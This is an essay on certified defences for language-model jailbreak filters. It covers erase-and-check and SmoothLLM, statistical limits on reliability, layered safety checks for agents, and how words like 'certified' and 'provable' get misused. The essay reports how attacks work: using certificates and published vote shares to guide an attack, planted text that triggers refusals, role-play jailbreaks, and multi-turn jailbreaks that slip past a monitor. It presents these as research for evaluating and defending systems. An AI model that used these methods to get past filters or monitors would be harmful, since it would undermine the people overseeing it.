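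Some products do limit how much text a customer can add. If a form sends a fixed request and lets the customer add at most 20 tokens at the end, a certificate against 20-token suffixes covers everything the customer can add. If erase-and-check uses a filter that isn't random, a prompt that passes can't be a request the filter would flag followed by a suffix of up to 20 tokens. The prompt could still be a harmful request that the filter doesn't recognise.

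Cullen and colleagues also show that a certificate for one measure of distance can guarantee little under another. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 in straight-line distance, the radius used for the 49% result on ImageNet, no longer applies once an attacker changes every number by slightly more than 0.13% of its range. The mismatch is worse for prompts, because a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

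### Using certificates to attack

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses certificates to find better attacks. The method starts from a correctly labelled picture and moves towards the classifier's decision boundary. At each step it looks up the certified radius and jumps further, because no change within the radius can alter the label. Once it reaches a picture with the wrong label, it uses that picture's certificate to make the change smaller, since any move back towards the original within the new radius keeps the wrong label.

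The abstract reports that the method found the smallest changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the median was 0.83, against 0.92 for the next best attack, and the search took about half a second per picture instead of two seconds.

The ImageNet results are less clear. The new attack succeeded on 63% of pictures at the lower noise level, and an older attack called PGD succeeded on 82%. The median change was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD. Each median covers only the pictures on which that attack succeeded, so part of the difference may come from the new attack failing on the harder pictures.

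None of this broke a certificate, because the successful changes were larger than the certified radius, typically by 56% on CIFAR-10. Cullen and colleagues recommend that a system release only its label. Hiding the radius isn't enough if the system publishes its vote shares, because an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use them to calculate the radius. The attack outperformed rival attacks even with a rough estimate of $\sigma$.

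The attacker in the experiments can compute how the model's output responds to each pixel. Someone with that much access could usually compute the certificates too, so keeping them secret mainly helps against attackers who can only query the system.

An attacker who alters a picture wants the change to be small so that people don't notice it, but small changes have little value in jailbreaks because the attacker usually writes the whole prompt and has nobody to hide it from. The advice about vote shares is more relevant to jailbreaks. If a filter reports that 62% of its votes were "harmful" and a rewording lowers this to 58%, the attacker knows that the rewording helped. Chen and colleagues found that random defences are hard to attack mostly because their randomness hides this kind of progress, which a published vote share would reveal.

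### Why small radii may still be worth proving

Mangal and colleagues wrote their paper because the practical impact of certification remained unclear after a decade of work. They note that companies deploy models that are open to attack and that few use certified defences. They justify the research by arguing that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. In one of their examples, a classifier calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. A classifier that changes its answer because of meaningless noise also relies on something that shouldn't matter, as does a filter that stops flagging the explosives request when someone adds gibberish. Proving that a filter doesn't have this fault rules out one way it could fail.

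They also prove a result about whole populations. If the true label never changes within a distance $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{accuracy under any attack of size at most } \varepsilon \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy at } \varepsilon.$$

Testing against known attacks can't support this statement, because a new attack may succeed more often. The inequality holds for the population, so a developer who has only a random sample still needs a statistical bound on the certified accuracy. The condition about true labels is reasonable for noise on a photograph but less so for prompts, where changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless.

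Mangal and colleagues see no way to define similarity of meaning precisely enough to certify it. Researchers could use a second model to judge whether two inputs mean the same thing, but an attacker might then fool both models. This difficulty explains why proofs concentrate on small edits, even though those often aren't the attacks that matter for jailbreaks.

The method that Mangal and colleagues favour isn't available for ordinary language models either. They argue that certification is worthwhile mainly when developers train a model for it, by limiting how fast its output can change as its input changes (a *Lipschitz* bound). Checking a decision then takes almost no time. The attention mechanism in ordinary language models has no such bound, and Mangal and colleagues leave modified versions to future research. Certifying a network after ordinary training is much slower. On a small image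 network, the best methods they cite needed up to five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of inputs.

Cullen and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that any certified improvement makes a model safer, even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this but expect users who see the word "guarantee" to become complacent and neglect other defences and further improvements. The second is that certificates are research tools for specialists, who understand the limits. They reply that specialists pass the results on to people who may not understand those limits.

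Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions about how companies will react to a certificate, which the paper doesn't measure. It cites research on privacy guarantees as a model for studying this. The danger is that a company adds a certified filter to its chatbot and then removes the existing protections or stops improving them, since the filter itself doesn't weaken them. A buyer can avoid this by treating the certified filter as one additional layer of protection.

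If a system abstains whenever a certificate is missing, attackers can also trigger abstentions on purpose, as Mangal and colleagues mention in a footnote. For example, someone could plant text in a web page so that an assistant refuses to summarise it. A provider that deploys a certified filter therefore needs to measure how often the filter rejects legitimate requests, both in ordinary use and under attack.

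### Small failure rates at full traffic

A defence is ready for production only if its failure rate is acceptable at the number of requests a real product receives. At one harmful answer per 10,000 requests, ten million requests produce about 1,000 harmful answers. If failures are independent, the count will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. Whether a company can accept this depends on the harm, since 1,000 rude replies may be tolerable but 1,000 working sets of bomb instructions are not.

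A system that passes every test can still give many harmful answers once deployed. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 harmful answers in ten million requests.

Now suppose that the rate really is 0.3%, and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 95\%.$$

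The two 95% figures match because the bound is the failure rate at which 1,000 tests would all be clean only 5% of the time, so an attacker's 1,000 attempts at that rate would also all fail only 5% of the time. In general, after $n$ clean tests, the highest failure rate the bound allows gives an attacker with $m$ attempts a success probability of $1 - 0.05^{m/n}$. For 100 attempts after 1,000 clean tests, this is 26%. To keep the success probability below 1% for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the developer would need about 298,000 clean tests.

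These figures are pessimistic because the true failure rate may be far below the bound. An assessor who considered every failure rate equally likely before the tests would put the chance of at least one successful attack in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%. Even so, 1,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker willing to make another 1,000 attempts.

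If attempts aren't independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. A model with no randomness gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't help. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. If a provider suspends accounts after 20 attempts, the chance of success with one account drops from 95% to about 6%, but an attacker with 50 accounts still has 1,000 attempts.

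### The reliability argument of 1993

Aviation engineers had already met this problem with far stricter targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA applied the same formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in $10^{10}$ hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

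Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether developers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but late bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

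Engineers can also run several independently written programs and put their outputs to a vote. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together on one input in a million. If they fail on the same inputs, all three fail together on one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the tiny failure rates that matter. Their argument applies directly to a chatbot with one filter before it and another after it, especially if all three come from similar language models. The developer can't multiply the three miss rates to get a combined rate without evidence that the misses are unrelated.

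Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering testing, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one alone, but they judged the gain too small to validate ultrahigh dependability.

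Standards differ on whether software reliability can be quantified statistically. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, warns that engineers can't quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* takes a middle view. It accepts that the methods won't suit every program but warns that ignoring them where they do may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

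Chatbots are in some ways easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli concede that their argument is weaker for a system that receives inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same target takes about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. A chatbot developer can run prompts on thousands of machines at once, so millions of tests are feasible. But testing also requires deciding whether each result is correct, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than running the test. For a chatbot, the judge makes that decision and sometimes gets it wrong.

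Whether testing is practical depends on how rare failures must be. To show with 95% confidence that a system will fail at most once, on average, in a given number of requests, a developer needs about three times that many tests, all without a failure. If a provider handles a million requests a day and can tolerate one catastrophic answer in ten years, it would need about 11 billion such tests, equivalent to thirty years of traffic. For rudeness, where one failure in 10,000 requests may be acceptable, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough.

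The best argument for worst-case proofs is that they can cover more cases than any amount of testing could. Erase-and-check, for example, covers $10^{90}$ suffixes with a short deduction. The developer still has to test how often the filter flags the original requests.

A 2020 study of self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, draws on both 1993 papers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as performing an intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that average benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this, because a working system also depends on memory, tools, permissions and human oversight. They propose borrowing engineering practices such as defining failures in advance, limiting where the system may operate, and monitoring it after release.

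Monitoring can reduce harm even when the failure rate isn't very low. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether safety always requires a very low rate. For a chatbot, the total harm from a jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. If 100 people each use it once a day, it produces about 200 harmful answers if fixed after two days and 36,500 if left for a year. For instructions that could cause mass casualties, even 200 answers would be far too many, and a later fix can't take them back.

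### What no single certificate covers

Engineers often justify a release with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A certificate can support one step of that argument. The table shows how much each main kind of chatbot certificate would contribute to such an argument.

| Certificate | Attacker who adapts | Reworded request | New version of the chatbot | Extra work per prompt |
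|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, 20-token suffixes | Covered, within 20 added tokens | Not covered | Still valid if the filter is unchanged | 21 filter runs |
| Vote over random deletions | Covered, within a few edits | Not covered | Still valid if the filter is unchanged | About 1,000 filter runs |
| SmoothLLM with measured instability | Not covered | Only attacks like those measured | Needs new measurements | About 10 answers and 10 verdicts |
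| Average over sampled traffic | Not covered | Covered in the proportions sampled | Needs a new sample | None |
| Guide-model bound on one exact answer | Covered for any prompt | Covered, but not if the answer is also reworded | Still valid if the guide and settings are unchanged | One guide check per proposed answer |

Only one certificate in the table, the guide-model bound, covers an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works, and it covers only exact answers. Combining several of these defences wouldn't extend that coverage.

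Long conversations raise the same difficulty. An average over samples can include them, but it doesn't cover an attacker who plans one. The guide-model bound holds for any conversation, but only for exact answers. The certificate for whole conversations applies only if each message differs from a reference by at most a few characters, and its published numbers come from sampled messages rather than the worst ones.

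Providers often replace models and change their instructions. A certificate still holds after such an update only if it doesn't depend on the chatbot. For example, a separate filter flags the same prompts after the provider changes the model behind it, although the new model may be able to do more harm with the prompts that get through.

The amount of extra computation also varies widely. For a provider that receives a million prompts a day, erase-and-check needs 21 million filter runs, while the deletion vote needs about a billion. SmoothLLM would generate about ten million answers instead of one million. A sampled average adds no computation per answer, but the developer has to pay for new labels each time the population or the model changes.

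The program that customers run can also differ from the algorithm in the proof. Cullen and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, which provides mathematical guarantees about personal data. Its proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and researchers have shown that attackers can exploit the rounding. Cullen and colleagues recommend open code and careful checks of both code and proofs, along the lines of the shared project OpenDP.

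### Layered guarantees for agents

A safe answer is weaker evidence of a safe system when the model can use tools. An *agent* is a language model that can act, for instance by sending emails, changing files or controlling a robot. A filter may correctly classify the sentence "I have moved the files" as harmless even if the agent has just deleted them.

In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues cite a test of sixteen agents in which none scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored much lower on the safety of their behaviour (30.4%) than on the safety of their content (68.4%).

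The paper proposes three layers of checks and illustrates them with a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's wishes and the home's rules before the robot moves. The operational layer checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for example by limiting the force of its arm.

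Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can replace these three, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. A filter that checks the plan can't account for a resident who steps into the corridor a minute later. Their argument is persuasive for robots. Their stronger claim, that every adequate design needs exactly three layers, is partly true by definition, because they count one component as several layers if it performs the checks in sequence. An agent that only edits documents may not need a layer for physical movement.

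Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers do their jobs. The robot is safe only if all three do. The simplest bound adds up the failure probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - (1-p_U) - (1-p_O) - (1-p_F).$$

With the paper's illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, the bound is 77%. It requires no assumption of independence. The developer can get an exact result by also measuring how well the later layers perform on plans that have passed the earlier ones. If these probabilities are $q_O$ for the operational layer and $q_F$ for the functional layer, then

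$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U\, q_O\, q_F.$$

With the paper's values of 94% for $q_O$ and 96% for $q_F$, this gives 85.7%. These values are higher than the later layers' overall rates of 90% and 92% because the user layer has already removed some difficult plans. At 85.7%, about one task in seven would involve a safety failure, so these numbers illustrate the method but would not justify using the robot.

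The paper presents another of its bounds, 83.0%, as a lower limit on safety, but it is an upper limit. The calculation adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, which overcounts the cases in which all three fail. The paper's table gives an exact value of 82.6% for the same inputs, which is below the claimed lower limit. Adding only two of the three pairs would give a valid lower limit of 81%. The table also gives 85.7% as an exact value, so the illustrative inputs for the two exact formulas can't all be true of the same robot.

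Bensalem and colleagues say that standard statistics don't apply directly to agents, because each step depends on the steps before it. They know of no method that handles both this dependence and layers of different kinds that may fail together because they share a language model. Until one exists, they call their bounds a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". The dependence makes it hard to treat steps as separate trials, but it matters less if the developer draws tasks at random, resets the agent before each one and counts each complete task as one trial. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to whole tasks, however random the agent's choices are. It stops applying if the agent carries memories from one task to the next, or if the mix of tasks changes.

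Testing whole tasks can also take fewer runs than certifying each layer separately. A developer needs about 30,000 clean runs of the complete system to show with 95% confidence that at most one task in 10,000 goes wrong. Certifying the layers separately and adding their failure probabilities would take about 123,000 clean runs per layer to reach the same target, if the permitted failures and statistical error are split equally among the layers.

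Separate layers have an advantage when the language model changes. The developer must estimate the probabilities again from new runs, but a limit on the robot arm's force can depend only on the robot's mechanics. If engineers have proved that the controller enforces this limit for any command, the proof remains valid with the new model.

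## How the words provable, certified and production-ready should be used

Researchers use "certified" in at least three ways, and there is a good argument for each. Published results described as "certified" can include a proof that a robot's arm can't exceed a force limit, a bound from 30,000 clean runs, and a count of blocked jailbreaks.

### Three usages

In the permissive usage, a result is certified if it comes with a theorem, stated assumptions and a confidence level. This usage has been normal since Cohen and colleagues' work on randomized smoothing. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a certificate in an appendix as information that lets an algorithm quantify the quality of its solution, and notes that the literature commonly calls an algorithm that supplies one "certified". Even Cullen and colleagues, who criticise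 how researchers present certificates, count both exact and high-probability methods as certified defences.

The best argument for this usage is practical. Deciding exactly whether a network has an adversarial input near a given one is NP-complete, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Deterministic methods therefore approximate, but they still usually need too much time and memory for large models. Randomized smoothing works with almost any model, and a developer can spread the votes over many processors.

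The statistical error can also be very small. For the deletion vote on a 50-token prompt, with five tokens per vote, certifying six replaced tokens at 99.9% confidence takes about 550 unanimous votes. With about 1,640 unanimous votes, the chance of a wrong certificate from statistical error falls to one in a billion, which is probably less than the chance of a mistake in the proof or the code.

But the permissive usage allows any probability, however low. *PROVEN* lists the largest changes to an image that it can "certify" with 5% confidence. That 5% is a probability over random noise, so the certificate guarantees only that at least 5% of random changes leave the label unchanged.

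Stricter authors use "provable" only for statements about every input in a stated set. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* describes a sound certifier as one that may fail to certify a safe input but never certifies an input that has an adversarial example nearby. *HCC+* (2026), a paper on how a model's attention mechanism retrieves information, calls its guarantees deterministic because they hold for every query within assumed bounds. It warns that probabilistic guarantees "do not rule out adversarial inputs".

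Under the strict usage, a critic can refute the claim by finding one bad input within the set. A bound on an average can remain true despite thousands of known jailbreaks, so a reader who mistakes it for a claim about every input will misjudge both what it protects against and what would count as evidence against it.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that nobody can verify a probabilistic robustness claim from a finite number of samples. This is true if "verify" means "establish with certainty". The paper also objects that the resulting guarantees stack one probability on another, but a plain sentence can state both: "With 99% confidence, at most 1% of random small changes fool the classifier."

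The strict usage goes too far if it excludes everything that involves sampling. A certificate from the deletion vote covers every replacement within its radius, and sampling only adds a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The bound in *C-SafeGen* also comes from a sample, but it limits only an average, not the result for any individual prompt. Readers need to know whether a guarantee covers individual prompts or only an average far more than they need to know whether it relied on sampling.

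A third view is that all these words are harmless if their scope is stated alongside them. *HCC+* takes roughly this position, saying that the choice between deterministic and probabilistic guarantees depends on the application. Cullen and colleagues want authors to present certificates as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions". Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ask that every defence come with a statement of its main assumption that users can test before an attacker does. The argument for this view is that no single word can convey the system, property, inputs, confidence level and assumptions, so readers would still have to ask about them if another word replaced "certified".

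Pratap and colleagues also show the risk of overlooking the scope. They collected 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In these prompts the request is part of the story, and with erase-and-check the attack success rate was 13.16% whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt was erased.

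Attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4 succeeded 24% of the time without the SmoothLLM defence and 38% of the time with it. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03 for this increase, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because they singled it out from many combinations of model and defence. These results don't contradict any theorem, since the theorems don't cover the prompts used.

The third view fails when the word appears without its scope. The conclusion of *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) begins by describing "a guaranteed jailbreaking defense method". A company could quote that sentence accurately without telling its customers which prompts the guarantee covers. The scope therefore needs to be in the same sentence as the word, because people quote sentences and titles more often than limitations sections.

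### Certification by an independent body

Outside research, a certificate usually means that somebody other than the maker has checked the product. The *conformity assessment* page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that ISO publishes with its electrical counterpart, IEC, defines an *attestation* as a statement that an object has been shown to meet specified requirements. If the maker issues the statement, it is a *declaration*. It is a *certification* only if it comes from a third party that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the object as a user. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control counts as the maker.

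By these definitions, the certificates for SmoothLLM and *C-SafeGen* are declarations, because the team that designed each defence also proved the theorem and ran the tests. Peer review doesn't change this, since reviewers judge a paper and don't attest that a running system meets a requirement.

The law doesn't always require an outside assessor either. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses "conformity assessment" for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. It lists eight areas of high-risk use, apart from products such as medical devices, which follow separate rules. In seven of these areas, providers assess their own systems and sign a declaration of conformity. In the eighth, biometrics, the procedure may involve an outside body. A system can therefore pass its assessment under the Act without being certified in ISO/IEC's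 sense.

Researchers could borrow some habits from the standards. ISO/IEC has terms for the range of objects that an attestation covers and for what happens after the attestation. Under *surveillance*, the assessor repeats the checks to keep the statement valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements. A paper about a language model has no such mechanism, so the word "certified" stays in its abstract after the provider has replaced the model.

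ISO/IEC also distinguishes two kinds of claim that safety reports often conflate. *Verification* confirms a claim about results already obtained, for example that none of 300 test prompts produced a harmful answer. *Validation* confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, for example that the chatbot will be safe for a bank's customers. Machine-learning researchers use "verified" differently. In the reinforcement-learning paper's appendix, a network is verified robust if no change within a known set can alter its decision. Replacing "certified" with "verified" would therefore still leave a claim ambiguous.

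The comparison with standards fails because an independent check does not make a weak claim stronger. An independent body could truthfully attest, for example, that a chatbot refuses all 520 AdvBench instructions. The standard also allows inspectors to rely on professional judgement, so a product may be certified without a theorem. By contrast, anyone can confirm the short argument for erase-and-check without trusting the people who wrote it. An outside check matters more for the measurement that goes with the proof, such as how often the filter flags the original requests.

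### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued about a similar phrase for two decades. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined several well-known security proofs. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of cryptographic systems and frequently leads to misleading papers.

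Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), before the printed version came out, and called their claims "utterly wrong". He argued that an attacker usually does something the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide, and rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline. Yet he also finds the phrase "provable security" inappropriate. He argues that scientists shouldn't call a system secure unless they can establish that it is, so "provable" adds nothing and suggests that unproved security is acceptable.

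Koblitz and Menezes returned to the subject in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019). They call "provable security" an oxymoron if "proof" has its strict mathematical sense. They prefer the word "argument" because people expect to question an argument but accept a theorem without reading it. They still agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that dismissing the proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be snobbery. Writing a proof forces people to state things precisely, and the proof rules out some kinds of attack so that testers can concentrate on others. The two camps disagree about how much weight proofs deserve, but both object to the name.

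Bluetooth shows how a valid proof can fail to protect a product. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve. Each device then shows a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

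A point on a curve has two coordinates. Lindell's proof assumed that the six digits depend on both, but real devices calculated them from only the first. An attacker between the two devices could replace the second coordinate with zero, and the displays would still match. In a quarter of cases, both devices then computed a key of zero, which the attacker knew. A language-model filter could fail in the same way if its certificate assumed one way of splitting text into tokens and the product used another.

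The comparison with cryptography also has limits, mainly because the assumptions differ. A typical cryptographic proof shows that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a hard mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, whereas finding a new jailbreak doesn't give anyone a way to solve such a problem.

Goldreich holds that the only assumptions we can justify about an attacker concern its computing power, and that it makes little sense to assume a particular strategy. Erase-and-check meets this standard within its scope, because its theorem assumes nothing about the added tokens except how many there are. SmoothLLM's certificate doesn't, because it depends on how particular attacks respond to random edits. Goldreich also considers what he calls the devil's argument, that if we have to assume something anyway, we might as well assume that the system is secure. He answers that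 people can judge simple, familiar assumptions more reliably than complicated ones. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* comes close to assuming that the system is secure. It assumes that most altered copies of an attack already fail, which leaves only the effect of the vote to prove.

Cryptographers can also define an attacker's success exactly, for instance as doing better than chance at guessing which of two messages was encrypted. With jailbreaks, a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded.

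### Five grades of claim

The grades below synthesize these usages, and no standards body prescribes them. Each is listed with the kind of evidence that would count against it, because identifying that evidence is often the quickest way to find out what an author means.

| Wording | What the claim covers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for all inputs in a set | Every input in the set, including the one an attacker would choose | One counterexample in the set |
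| Proved with confidence over the procedure's own sampling | Every input in the set, with a small chance that the certificate is wrong | Counterexamples to more certificates than the confidence level allows |
| Bounded on average for a named distribution | The failure rate over prompts or answers drawn from that distribution | A fresh random sample with a clearly higher failure rate |
| Conditional on a measured assumption | Attacks that behave as the assumption requires | An attack that breaks the assumption makes the claim inapplicable |
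| Measured on a test set | The tests that somebody ran | A repeat of the same tests with a different result |

The order reflects how much each claim rules out when an attacker can choose any input the claim covers. It doesn't rank usefulness, since a bound for average traffic is often more useful to a provider than a proof about a few tokens.

"Provable" suits claims about every input in a set, as long as the sentence names the set and gives the confidence level, if there is one. Researchers have used "certified" for too long to restrict it in the same way, so a paper can reasonably also use it for a bound on an average if the same sentence names the distribution. On a product page, "certified" should mean that an independent party has attested to the claim, because buyers are likely to expect an outside check. If a result depends on a measured assumption, the headline should state that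 assumption as a condition. For results on a test set, "tested" is enough.

Many claims combine several grades, so each part needs its own label. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, call the lower bound from their tree search "sound" and describe the bounds from sampling as correct only up to a chosen confidence level.

The next table applies the grades to six claims about language models.

| Work | Its own wording | What the evidence supports | An accurate sentence |
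|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | "Certifying LLM Safety" | A proof about added suffixes, combined with a measurement on 520 requests | Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 listed requests, and no suffix of up to 20 tokens can lower that rate under erase-and-check. |
| Cheng and colleagues | "deterministic certificate of safety" | A measured fall in attack success, and a sampled vote with a faulty formula for its radius | GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. With 70% of tokens visible, the proof certifies no edits. |
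| Nazeri and colleagues | "formal safety certification of LLMs" | Bounds for one prompt at a time, with harm defined by a judge | For one bomb request, the chance that Llama 3.2 3B uses a forbidden word is at least $6.0 \times 10^{-7}$ and, with 95% confidence, at most 4.9%. |
| *C-SafeGen* | "provably safe LLMs" | A high-confidence bound on an average score | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail's average risk score on prompts from the calibration population is at most $\hat r$. |
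| *Towards Realistic Guarantees* | "actionable safety guarantees" | A formula that holds if each suffix is as fragile as the fitted average | If a suffix survives at most 5% of the edits that change six or more of its characters, ten copies stop it at least 99.99% of the time in the paper's example. |
| Liu and colleagues | "not violated in practice" | Two mild attacks that didn't push safety below the claimed limit | Random edits and prewritten conversations left more conversations safe than the limit requires. Neither attack searched for the worst message. |

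The accurate sentences are longer, but most would fit in an abstract. They also show that some of the original phrases describe very different results. "Provably safe" refers to an average score from a guardrail model, while the milder "certifying" refers to a proof that holds for any suffix.

### One abstract rewritten

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* offers the clearest case for a full rewrite. Its abstract reports the fall in GCG's success rate, gives 94.1% for performance on harmless tasks, and ends by claiming robustness against "all adversarial variants within a provable radius". With the theorem corrected, the evidence would support something like this:

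The defence asks a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge a request many times, each time from a random part of its tokens, and follows the majority. In tests, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an automatic suffix attack, from 84.2% to 1.2%. When each judgment uses 40% of the request's tokens and more than 90% of all possible judgments agree, replacing any one token can't change the majority. When each uses 10% of a request of at least 100 tokens and more than 98% agree, replacing any six tokens can't change it. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence over the random choice of judgments. The model scores 34.2% on the MMLU exam when it sees 10% of the tokens and 68.3% when it sees 90%. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted words or reworded requests, and they don't show that the majority was right about the original request.

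The rewrite drops "deterministic" and the inconsistent 94.1%, and it puts the certificates next to their cost.

A final version would also specify the judge used to measure the 1.2%, the number of attempts, and the share of tokens the model received in those tests. Without that last detail, a reader might combine an attack result from one setting with a certificate from another.

### What "production-ready" requires

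A theorem can't show that a defence is ready for production, because readiness depends on how the whole system runs. According to Cullen and colleagues, certification research has stayed at low technology readiness levels, and papers rarely compare the resources different methods need. VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for neural-network verifiers, makes such comparisons on shared code and prescribed hardware, but it leaves out randomized smoothing.

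Pratap and colleagues propose a short audit before deployment. The operator writes down the defence's assumption, does the arithmetic, measures harm as well as protection, and tries at least one attack that takes several messages. The arithmetic alone can rule out a certificate. Suppose a defence takes a vote among five altered copies and uses a two-sided 95% interval. Even if all five agree, the lower bound on the majority's true share is only $0.025^{1/5}$, or about 48%, so the vote needs at least six copies to certify that a majority exists.

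Drawing on both papers and on ISO/IEC's terms, a claim that a defence is production-ready should come with evidence on these points:

1. The versions and settings of the model, filter and judge, and the use that the claim covers.
2. The failure rate on a random sample of traffic from that use, with its confidence level and the number of harmful answers a day that it allows.
3. The share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks or answers worse, and any model on which it makes attacks more successful.
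4. The results of attacks by people who know how the defence works, including attacks spread over a conversation.
5. The cost and delay per request at peak traffic, and what the system does if the defence itself stops responding.
6. An outside review of the code, including whether it does what any theorem assumes.
7. A monitoring plan that says who watches for failures and which events would suspend the claim.

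The audit's results show why conversations belong on this list. DeepSeek-r1 resisted all 100 single-message jailbreaks with no defence. When Pratap and colleagues split harmful goals over four messages, the same model was jailbroken in 75.7% of conversations, even with a monitor checking each one. Across the six models, the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak. The monitor's stopping rule has a proof of optimality, but the proof requires each harmful turn to look more suspicious than ordinary traffic, and these turns looked polite.

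A research paper doesn't need to supply all seven. It can describe a prototype with a measured cost and leave the term "production-ready" to whoever operates the system.

### Does careful wording make good work look weak?

An author who writes "bounds the average guardrail score" competes for attention with authors who write "provably safe". Reviewers may prefer the paper with the bolder claim, and a company may fund it. An author who adopts careful wording when others don't could lose out even if their work is better.

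Loose wording also hurts good work. Chen and colleagues report an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens from a sound proof, while Cheng and colleagues report 14.6 from a faulty formula. Both use the same term, so a reader who compares the numbers will choose the defence with the invalid radius. If researchers had to state in each abstract which edits their proof covers and at what setting, readers would recognise the smaller number as an achievement.

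Precise wording can also make a strong result sound stronger. A reader can't tell from the word "certified" that erase-and-check covers every short suffix, or that the guide-model bound of Emde and colleagues holds for any prompt. Precise wording narrows a claim most when a general word was used for a narrow result, and buyers need to know about such claims before relying on them.

Authors who carefully state the limits of their safety claims are at a disadvantage as long as doing so is voluntary. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by requiring any sentence in an abstract that uses "provable", "certified" or "guaranteed" to also name the inputs it covers and the assumption it depends on.
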